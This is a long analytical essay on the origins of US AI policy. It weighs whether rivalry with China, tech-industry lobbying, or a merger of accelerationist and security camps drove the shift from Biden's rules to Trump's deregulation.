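Biden's officials turned the worry into law in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. According to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also covered other goods if the buyer meant to use them for supercomputers or chip factories. Transformer also lists model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, among the restricted items, but Biden's officials did not restrict those until January 2025. According to the bureau, the equipment limits took effect on 7 October, and limits on Americans helping certain Chinese chip factories followed five days later. These security measures caused chip companies to lose sales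 and forced engineers to stop work.

ChatGPT came out the following month. Over the next two years, according to Transformer, some of Biden's senior officials came to accept that AGI might arrive soon, that progress might then become very fast, and that the first to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length.

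Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would exist by 2027. He argued that such systems could then do AI research themselves, so a small lead would widen quickly. A country a few months ahead might have vastly superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. It could use that advantage to develop superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and missile defenses good enough to make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete seriously and believed the survival of the free world was at stake.

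If months really are decisive, almost any delay looks intolerable, which makes the essay the most powerful version of the race argument. But it assumes that whoever builds a superintelligent system can control it, and Amadori and colleagues point out that many experts reject this assumption. Without that control, building the system first would not be a victory. Aschenbrenner also proposed a way to end the race. Once the US was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

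In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, introduced a presidential memorandum on AI to officers and officials at the National Defense University (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He said the US risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" unless it deployed AI faster, a line that FedScoop quoted. The memorandum made it easier for security agencies to buy AI and set rules for how they could use it. DW reported that Sullivan wanted those agencies to be faster than America's rivals and described the plan as a way of managing AI's risks as well as using its power.

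A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went further. Its *Recommendations* began by asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Within weeks, Trump chose one of the commission's members, Jacob Helberg, for the State Department. The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, was an odd model for deregulation because the government owned it, paid for it and decided who could know about it. Trump's first big AI announcement after taking office was instead Stargate, a data-center program for which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other companies promised $500 billion.

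### The rules that came from the same worry

This evidence makes a strong case that the goal of beating China is older than e/acc. The case that this goal led to deregulation is much weaker, because Biden's officials had the same goal and still wrote rules. According to Transformer, Axios reporters who interviewed these officials found that every background conversation "came back to China". The same officials required the largest developers to report safety tests, founded an AI Safety Institute and restricted chip sales.

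Biden administration officials treated safety as compatible with staying ahead in the race. The day before Sullivan's speech, they explained the new memorandum to reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024). They said Biden had ordered it in the same October 2023 executive order that created the reporting duty, and that he wanted it to "maintain our edge over rivals" and build "effective safeguards." The two aims fit together if, as the Commission had argued in 2021, people adopt a technology sooner when they have reason to trust it. A government that expects AI to become a weapon also has reason to find out what the newest models can do.

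Washington feared China both when it added rules and when it removed them, so the fear cannot by itself explain the change. The policy toward American developers changed with the party in the White House. Most of the major statements on AI and China between 2017 and 2024 that cited American leadership as a reason for lighter regulation came from Trump's first administration and from individual politicians like Hurd. The Commission wanted spending, SCSP wanted better regulators, and Biden's staff wanted testing. It is hard to see how the fear could have grown much after 2024 among people who already brought every conversation back to China, though a defender of the security explanation could argue that it did.

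Some observers thought in early 2025 that Trump was abandoning the security outlook altogether. In February, the Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who generally favor open markets in digital technology, noted that Trump had called the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "a very good development" and denied that it was a security threat. The group contrasted this with the previous seven years of restrictions. In 2018 Congress had passed laws on export controls and foreign investment. Since then, regulators had pushed Chinese telecom companies out of the US market, Biden had limited American investment in Chinese technology, and Congress had voted to ban TikTok or force its sale. On this reading, Trump's repeal of Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris were part of a shift from security toward economic competition.

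The group did not claim that the shift would last. Senator Hawley had just introduced a bill to ban AI trade and research with China, and the leaders of the House committee on China, from both parties, wanted more limits on chips. The group asked whether Trump could restrain Congress or would use trade restrictions as leverage in negotiations. The group's early judgment is useful, but it measures security policy by how far the US restricts commerce with China. Someone can relax those restrictions and still want to beat China. Sacks and Krishnan, for example, defined victory as a world running on American technology. The later fights over chip exports are better evidence of whether hawks would accept that definition.

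### A shared goal and an open method

Xiao Qian, who works on security policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a different explanation in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025). Xiao finds that Trump and Biden both saw AI as vital to security and the economy and wanted the US to stay ahead, but differed over how to do it. Xiao attributes Trump's choice of deregulation to the "tech right", conservative entrepreneurs and investors such as Sacks and Peter Thiel, and to their belief in "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before trying something new. On this account, the national-security consensus explains Trump's goal but not his choice of deregulation to reach it. The claim about the tech right is the weaker one, because Xiao infers the group's influence from the jobs its members held and from the similarity between their ideas and the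 policy. Vought had stated much the same preference in writing in 2020, before most of the group had any part in AI policy.

Defenders of the security explanation can accept the first half and reply that a consensus never had to choose the method. A lead over China is a difference:

lead = American capability − Chinese capability

A government can increase America's lead over China by helping American developers, holding Chinese developers back, or preventing China from stealing American technology. Biden's chip controls targeted Chinese capability. The race argument for deregulation concerns only American capability and assumes that rules reduce it. People who agree that the lead is important can disagree about that assumption, as Sullivan and Vought evidently did.

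Circumstances might also have made deregulation more attractive to hawks. In 2021 the Commission feared most that nobody would spend enough. By 2025, as Xiao notes, Meta alone planned to spend $65 billion on a data-center complex, about twice what the Commission had wanted the government to spend on civilian AI research each year. The two kinds of spending are different, but a hawk could conclude from such sums that money was no longer the problem, and that the state could help most by speeding up permits, supplying electricity and removing rules. This is probably the best explanation of how the old consensus could have led to the Action Plan without accelerationism. It explains faster permits for data centers better than it explains ending safety reports, which cost a large company very little. Sullivan also faced nearly the same facts in October 2024 and kept the safeguards.

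The consensus survived the change of government. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations published a task force report by Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues (2025), *U.S. Economic Security*, whose subtitle, "Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies", shares a slogan with the Action Plan. Justin Muzinich had been deputy treasury secretary in Trump's first term, and Gina Raimondo was the Biden commerce secretary who had called accelerationism too dangerous for AI.

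But Trump departed from the consensus on immigration. Schmidt, the Commission and SCSP had all asked for more skilled immigrants, arguing that scarce talent would decide the race, and Trump made visas for skilled workers far more expensive. An administration that took its AI policy from the security establishment would probably not have done that. Trump's administration seems to have kept the establishment's goal but chosen methods that its officials already liked, such as lighter regulation.

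## The view that China was the industry's argument for what it already wanted

By April 2018, Facebook was telling senators that strict rules would help China. That was four years before e/acc began and almost seven years before Trump revoked Biden's AI order. According to the industry explanation, technology companies have used the race argument ever since to get things they already wanted, such as weaker privacy rules or faster permits for data centers. If this is right, it fills the main gap in the security explanation. Officials already wanted to stay ahead of China, and companies would have persuaded them that regulating less was the way to do it.

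### Privacy and antitrust

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), testified in 2018 because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that Americans would fall behind if the law restricted work on things like facial recognition, according to Transformer. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes, which included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case he was asked about breaking up his company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the notes in a 2023 report on the "AI arms race".

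Zuckerberg did not mean to publish the notes, but he wrote them as a script for a public hearing. They show that he had the argument ready and leave open whether he believed it. His earlier conduct gives more reason to doubt that he did. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have sincerely changed his mind about China over the next two years, but the change came just as the new opinion became useful to him.

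His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, argued similarly in 2019 that people who worried about the size of American technology companies should also consider the Chinese ones, which nobody was going to break up. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper on the security dangers of four antitrust bills in the House. The association pointed out that one bill would have limited mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and that another would have made the companies share data with outside organizations, including foreign ones. Twelve former senior security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the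 AI race with China as an argument against parts of a federal privacy bill.

None of these bills became law, but most bills fail, so their defeat is weak evidence that talk of China worked. Such talk often failed to sway officials who could act without Congress. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook in December 2020, while Trump was still president. In July 2021 Biden rejected the industry's argument outright in an order on competition, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The lobbyists' description of China as unregulated was also out of date. The AI Now Institute points out that China's government was by then enforcing antitrust law against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and writing data-protection laws.

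The institute arranged statements, white papers, commissions and bills in a timeline and concluded that the race argument had grown from an occasional talking point into a fixed position shared by companies, the military and politicians. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft published a similar timeline and called the argument a shield against regulation. These timelines show who said what and when, but they are poor evidence of how much China mattered because they leave out the occasions when the same companies talked about jobs, start-ups or free speech instead.

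### The campaign against California's safety bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was the first US proposal to require developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. OpenAI also opposed the bill, fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential", as the AI Now Institute notes.

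OpenAI argued in its defense that such rules should come from the federal government, which fits what Altman told the Senate in 2023. It fits less well with the company's March 2025 recommendations to the new administration on federal policy. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and for voluntary cooperation with Washington, but did not repeat Altman's request for licenses.

The dates only partly fit the AI Now Institute's suggestion that companies gave up their support for rules as power in Washington shifted toward deregulation. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was president and the election was undecided. The industry had therefore started to turn against binding rules before Trump could reward it for doing so, which helps the industry explanation.

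Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, as the campaign wanted, but it is not clear that China had anything to do with his decision. The website's warning may have moved some voters, but the people whose reasons are on record gave different ones. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom against the bill, summing up their concern as its effect on "the innovation economy of California". In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them for anything risky. A governor of the state where most of the affected companies are based would have had reason to raise these ordinary economic and regulatory objections even if China had no AI industry.

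### Requests to the second Trump administration

Scale AI prepares data for training AI systems and sells AI services to the US military. Its head, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code in the ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had already told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

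Military contractors gain more from the spending a race brings than from deregulation. The Pentagon's request for AI money grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in those years Scale and Palantir both lobbied for more and cited China. Scale also stood to gain from safety testing. Three weeks after the advertisement, it announced that it would evaluate models with the government's AI Safety Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says the industry uses the arms race to avoid safety scrutiny of military AI in particular. She may be right, but "win the AI war" was as much a demand for a bigger government role as for a smaller one.

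OpenAI's comments on the future Action Plan, sent to the White House in March 2025, are the fullest example of a company using China to argue for lighter rules. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the contest with China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. It wrote that Trump's policies could ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevails over the Communist Party's version. It warned that if developers did not get access to copyrighted data, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

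OpenAI got much of what it asked for. In the Action Plan that July, the administration promised faster permits, pushed agencies to adopt AI and discouraged state rules. The plan left out copyright, although Trump said at its launch that developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models were trained on. But the White House had received about 10,000 comments on the plan, many from companies with similar wishes, and its officials had wanted lighter rules before OpenAI wrote to them. The overlap between OpenAI's requests and the plan therefore doesn't show that China was the reason the administration was receptive.

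Meta paid for much of its campaigning through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group's head, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also set up two super PACs, one for policy in California and one for candidates in other states.

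These funds came too late to explain either the revocation of Biden's order or the Action Plan. They targeted state legislators and the Congress to be elected in November 2026. They are better evidence of what the companies thought would persuade voters, since the companies could have made a purely economic complaint about 50 sets of rules, but their advertisers chose to talk about China.

The China argument seems to have worked best on officials who already wanted what the industry was asking for. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, but the argument has not always worked. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the US would otherwise lose to China, and Congress still refused to pass it.

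### Research on who spread the argument

Evidence that companies used the race argument does not prove that officials learned it from them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs that officials had in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then went through 15 hours of testimony, grouping passages of about three lines by theme. Ten witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was about 48% or 63%.

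Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up. The first two are that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests, so restricting them is faintly unpatriotic. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked videos, warned against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

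Leach writes that senators took up these ideas after the industry laid them out, but the order of the quotations does not support this. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons could have heard the idea from a lobbyist earlier, but he could just as easily have got it from the National Security Commission or other hawks who had been saying such things since 2017. Leach also doesn't count how often each theme came up, and a single subcommittee is a small sample. The study is better evidence that senators and executives shared these assumptions than that senators got them from the executives.

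In most versions of the race argument, China is dangerous because its companies face few restraints, but Gupta used China as an example of too much state control. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, yet both lead to the conclusion that Congress should leave American companies alone. When people reach the same recommendation from opposite accounts of the facts, it is reasonable to suspect that the recommendation came first. However, different speakers gave these accounts, and each may have believed his own.

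Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in a book chapter called "The most dangerous fiction" that the idea of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He writes, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thinks China's government is mostly pursuing something else. He does see a race to AGI between American companies. In The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify their race and to lobby against oversight.

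His phrase "US-associated actors" includes think tanks, retired generals and government commissions as well as companies, so even if he is right about the fiction, the industry may not be its main author. He and Heeks, who reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war", found that officials and policy commentators had largely driven that framing because they saw military uses for AI. Their review attributes to critics the charge that the framing benefits technology firms and military contractors.

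Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues examine the industry's role in more detail, tracing how companies have used China to promote export controls and military partnerships as well as lighter rules. Their study, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites as "When the chips are down", is the basis for much of the history published in Transformer. Two of the four researchers wrote and edited that history. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the think tanks behind the chip controls. That is a reason to check its account of the accelerationists' allies with some care, though it also criticizes its funder's allies and lists the foundation among the influences on Biden's policy.

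### Opposite requests from the same premise

Anthropic was one of the companies that wanted export controls. Its head, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", crediting the idea to a draft from RAND. A group of allied democracies would build up their AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then use their lead to offer authoritarian countries a choice. Those countries could become more democratic and share in the economic benefits, or they could face a coalition whose armed forces had much better AI. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, which also ends with an offer to share the benefits, and both depend on a lead large enough to bargain with.

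In September 2025 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). At the same event Lisa Su, who heads the chip designer AMD, also supported controls on the most advanced chips but wanted more of the world to build on American technology. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Senator Ted Cruz, who also spoke at the event, thought beating China should come before regulating AI.

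| Company | What it asked for in China's name | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | More data centers, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Cheaper growth and a large customer |
| Nvidia | Freer chip sales abroad | More customers |
| Scale AI | A national effort to win the "AI war" | More military contracts |
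| Meta, through American Edge | No patchwork of state laws | Lower legal costs |

All five started from the premise that America must beat China, which doesn't lead to any of these requests by itself. A company has to add a claim about how to win. Anthropic said that chips are the bottleneck, and Nvidia said that Chinese developers will depend on American chips if they can buy them. In every row, the added claim suits the company's business. That is decent evidence that commercial interest shapes what companies think, or at least say, competition with China requires. The evidence would be stronger if companies didn't lobby mostly about things that affect their profits, which means a list of lobbying campaigns will always make them look self-interested. People who work for years at a company that exports chips may also come to believe in chip exports.

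Anthropic's attitude to rules is harder to fit into the pattern, because it was willing to accept some that would bind Anthropic itself. It opposed an early version of SB 1047, then told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Vance's argument in Paris, that established companies like rules because small rivals cannot afford them, explains this case poorly, since the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on a model. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI partly because its pace alarmed them, some years before the bill existed.

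The companies' opposite requests are a bigger problem for the view that invoking China got companies what they wanted. Biden's officials cited China when they restricted chip sales, much as Anthropic wanted. By September 2025, Trump's officials were planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Both administrations had heard the China-race argument from all sides, so it can't explain why they chose differently.

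Personal connections might explain it. Transformer describes a different set of companies, investors and foundations close to each administration. Biden's officials listened to Schmidt, Anthropic and the think tanks that wanted to contain China. Trump's top AI appointees had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel. Thiel co-founded PayPal, where Sacks had been chief operating officer, and put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. In this version of the industry explanation, companies influenced the White House mainly through the people who worked there, and needed the China argument for audiences outside it, such as Congress, state legislatures and voters.

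This version is more plausible than the one in which lobbyists talked officials into a false belief, but its weakness is that Kratsios already favored light regulation as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he worked for Scale. Donations do not settle the matter either. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to an inaugural fund that raised a record $239 million. Because so many companies gave the same amount, a donation of that size bought no advantage over the other donors.

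### Sincere speakers and sound arguments

Even the industry's critics accept that many of these people mean what they say. Transformer has "no doubt" that some are true believers, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that some speakers believe the story while others may be inflating the threat. Outsiders usually cannot tell who is sincere. Shortly after Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival depended on AI, he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. A cynic and a sincere believer would both have started such a fund, so the fact that he profits from his prediction is almost no evidence about his sincerity.

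The officials who heard the industry's argument were probably sincere about China, because they stressed it even more in private than in public. Biden's senior staff also discussed ethics, misinformation and lost jobs in public, but they told Axios reporters privately, in effect, that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first.

Lobbyists didn't need to convert these officials to influence policy. An official who is already worried about China still has to choose among many possible measures, and companies can propose one and supply the technical details. But Biden's staff heard the case against rules many times and kept the reporting duty anyway. Some people who fully accept the premise about China also support rules. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on how worries about China shaped debates over privacy, antitrust and AI in turn, argues that America's lead is large enough,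 and AI risky enough, to justify safety rules even if they slow innovation somewhat.

Companies can also reply that an argument isn't false because somebody profits from it. They are right, though critics of the industry sometimes write as if they weren't. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says Washington has misunderstood the contest but grants that the competition is real and the strategic worries are genuine. If rules really would make America lose its lead, that would be true even if Meta had paid for every advertisement that said so. A critic has to show that the rules in question would do little to reduce the lead, or that the lead matters less than people suppose, and evidence about who paid for the advertisements doesn't establish either point.

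Who funded an argument matters more when listeners can't check it themselves. Anyone could read the 2021 House bills to see whether the limits on mergers applied to foreign companies, but the public can't check claims about secret programs this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. OpenAI got its first billion from Microsoft in 2019. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

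## The view that the two camps merged, and the wording of the official documents

In July 2023 Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). The official hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, he said, but wanted American companies to win when the conversation turned to China's plans for AI. This sounds like a description of an effective lobbying argument, which would fit the industry explanation. But Andreessen also told Rogan that he thought the contest with China mattered more than the domestic debates, and three months later he declared that he believed in accelerationism. According to the merger explanation, enough influential people had combined the two sets of ideas before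 2025 that it is partly a mistake to ask whether accelerationists or hawks won.

### What a merger would look like

The claim that one camp absorbed the other can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Accelerationists adopted security language. The evidence would be accelerationists who kept asking for the same policies while China appeared among their reasons.
- Security institutions adopted accelerationist policy. The evidence would be an agency or think tank that used to ask for testing or federal spending and later asked for fewer rules, preferably for the accelerationists' reasons.
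- The same people held both views. The evidence would be individuals who argued for both over several years, including when the two conflicted or when one of them was bad for business.

Asking which camp won stops making sense only if the same people held both views. Accelerationists would still have won if they had borrowed the hawks' vocabulary and argument, or if they had persuaded security agencies to stop wanting rules.

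### Texts that joined the two arguments

In June 2023 Andreessen's firm, a16z, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He dismissed the common fears that AI will kill people, ruin society, end employment or cause crippling inequality. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it, but thought existing laws and AI-powered defenses could deal with that. Near the end he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", and wanted AI in the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

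He then proposed that large companies and start-ups build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers, and that governments work with companies on defenses against misuse. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* describes the plan's ultimate goal as global dominance for Western AI.

Most of this plan does not depend on China. Andreessen had already argued that AI would make nearly everyone richer, and that argument would justify building quickly even if China had no AI industry. So the essay fits the idea that accelerationists added security language to conclusions they had already reached. The dates fit that idea less well, because he published the essay four months before *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He seems to have held both views throughout 2023, so he is a better example of someone who combined them than of an accelerationist who took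 up the China argument later.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, pointed out a conflict between the two sets of ideas. Defense against cyberattacks and biological weapons is normally a government's job, but Andreessen wanted the government to stay out of AI. Jacobs concluded that Andreessen would welcome the government as a source of money but not as a regulator. He also asked why America could not thwart China's plans without enriching investors like Andreessen. The charge about money is a little unfair, since Andreessen also wrote that AI start-ups should receive no government assistance. But Jacobs was right about the conflict, which also arises with open-source AI. A China hawk would at least have mentioned that Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as anyone else, and Andreessen did not.

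Andreessen later defended open source as a security measure. At his firm's 2024 American Dynamism summit, he talked with the economist Tyler Cowen about why open-source AI is important for national security and about the best and worst parts of Biden's AI order, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*. The firm uses the name "American Dynamism" for its investments in companies that it thinks serve the national interest, in fields such as defense, aerospace and manufacturing. It introduced the same conversation, in a16z's *American Dynamism*, with the claim that a better economy and a safer world are possible only if America leads. Light regulation and military orders are both good for business for an investor in AI start-ups and defense companies, so the firm had a reason to join the two arguments whether or not its partners believed them.

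In July 2024, Trump's allies were drafting an executive order that combined the China-race and accelerationist arguments, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). In a section titled "Make America First in AI", the president would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and order an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". New "industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. These agencies offered something to both camps, because they would test the models, as hawks wanted, without giving that job to regulators.

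Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, took part in the drafting. A spokeswoman for the institute told the newspaper that the document was not its official position, and Trump's campaign did not adopt it. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 used only half of the combination. It included a review of what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, but no Manhattan Projects or industry-led agencies. He may have wanted a short order in his first week. Still, if both camps had agreed on the draft as a program, his first order on AI would probably have included more of its military half.

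### Palantir, Thiel and the defense start-ups

The people most likely to have sincerely held both views work in or around defense technology. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, and his investment fund was an early backer of Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. The Washington Post noted that key executives at Palantir, Anduril and Scale had supported Trump. Such companies benefit from freedom to build and from a government that buys their products, so their managers don't have to choose between accelerationism and security in most disputes.

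Jacob Helberg is the clearest link between the two camps. He worked for Palantir and sat on the commission that asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. He also helped found the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress. Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a summit that the forum hosted with *All-In*, a podcast David Sacks co-hosts, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. The joint summit shows that a group co-founded by a hawk and a podcast co-hosted by an accelerationist were on good terms, but it doesn't show that they agreed.

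*Silicon Valley's Embrace of National Security Will be All-Encompassing Under Trump* (Chen 2024) traces the combination to Biden's government. Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, describes three aims of Biden's technology policy: protecting people from AI's harms, acting against deceptive and anticompetitive companies, and pursuing an industrial policy that officials justified by fear of China. Officials had needed that fear to get Congress to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, a $52.7 billion law to revive American chipmaking. Two weeks after the 2024 election, Chen predicted that Trump would drop the first two aims and keep the third.

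That was a good forecast, but it doesn't show that security institutions had adopted accelerationist policy. Chen's best evidence is that Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security contained many exceptions and weak oversight. But security agencies have long wanted exceptions from rules, and an agency that wants to use AI freely may still want private developers to report to it.

Hausenloy's (2025) account of the factions around Trump, published in the online magazine UnHerd that April, supports only a partial merger of the two camps. He placed Andreessen's firm, Meta and Nvidia among the accelerationists, who he thought had the most power over policy and used China "as a shield against regulation". He divided the hawks into an "Accelerate America" group, which wants to remove whatever slows American developers, and a "Chinese Obstruction" group, which wants to hold China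 back by limiting chip sales, keeping model weights secret and testing AI systems for security risks. He put the populist right in a separate faction that distrusts the whole project of building "machine gods".

According to Hausenloy, a hawk's choice between these approaches depends on how dangerous the hawk thinks AI is. A hawk who thinks America might lose control of an advanced system sees little gain in building it sooner, so prefers to slow China down. The most cautious obstructionists would even have America restrain its own work in return for a verifiable agreement that inspectors could check. Therefore only the "Accelerate America" hawks merged with the accelerationists, and mainly over domestic rules. Hausenloy is not a neutral observer, since he recommends containing China and then negotiating a deal with it. He also offers no way to tell an "Accelerate America" hawk from an accelerationist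 who has adopted arguments about China, because the two want the same thing on most questions of domestic regulation.

### From "leadership" to "dominance"

Trump's order of February 2019 described the United States as "the world leader" in AI research. Six years later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dominance is a more ambitious goal than leadership, because a dominant country is ahead of others and can also expect them to follow its standards or depend on its products.

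Andreessen had used the exact phrase "global AI dominance" nineteen months earlier, but the match would not be surprising even if nobody in the White House had read his essay. Eric Schmidt had talked about "AI dominance" in 2017, and a law firm had applied the word "dominance" to the first Trump administration's AI policy in 2020. Trump also uses the word in other fields, and three weeks after the AI order he created a National Energy Dominance Council.

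Another phrase in the January 2025 order, "human flourishing", has a closer match in the Republican platform of July 2024. In the Federal Register text, the purposes of AI dominance are "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The platform had promised to repeal Biden's order and support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump's staff had good reason to reuse their own party's words, so the platform is a more likely source for "human flourishing" than any accelerationist or security text.

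The rest of the January order contains little about security. Trump did not name China or any other rival. He credited America's position to free markets, research institutions and an entrepreneurial spirit. To keep that position, he said, developers must make systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Besides ordering a general review of Biden's policies, he gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Someone who read only this order would probably attribute the policy to free-market belief and the quarrel over "woke AI", and put national security third.

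By July, the China-race argument was easier to detect in the official documents. In a quotation at the front of *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump warned that global competitors were racing to exploit AI and called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The officials who signed the introduction wrote that the country was in a race "to achieve global dominance", and three sentences later that Trump had called on it "to retain dominance". These statements contradict each other. The difference affects the race argument, because a country that already dominates has some room for rules that might seem too slow to one that still has to win.

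Trump and his staff never completely replaced "leadership". In the December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House presented leadership in AI as the way to achieve security and "dominance across many domains". In an earlier draft, described in Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, the drafters made deregulation part of the goal by seeking dominance through a "minimally burdensome, uniform national policy framework". In June 2026, when the White House addressed the security of frontier models, the stated aim was to remain "the global leader in AI innovation", according to its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

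People also disagreed about what dominance meant. Sacks told reporters at the launch of the Action Plan that to win the race "you need to have the biggest ecosystem", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Like Krishnan, he measured success by customers. That definition would suit an investor or exporter, but a hawk who worries about cyberattacks or weapons cares more about what the best systems can do and who has them.

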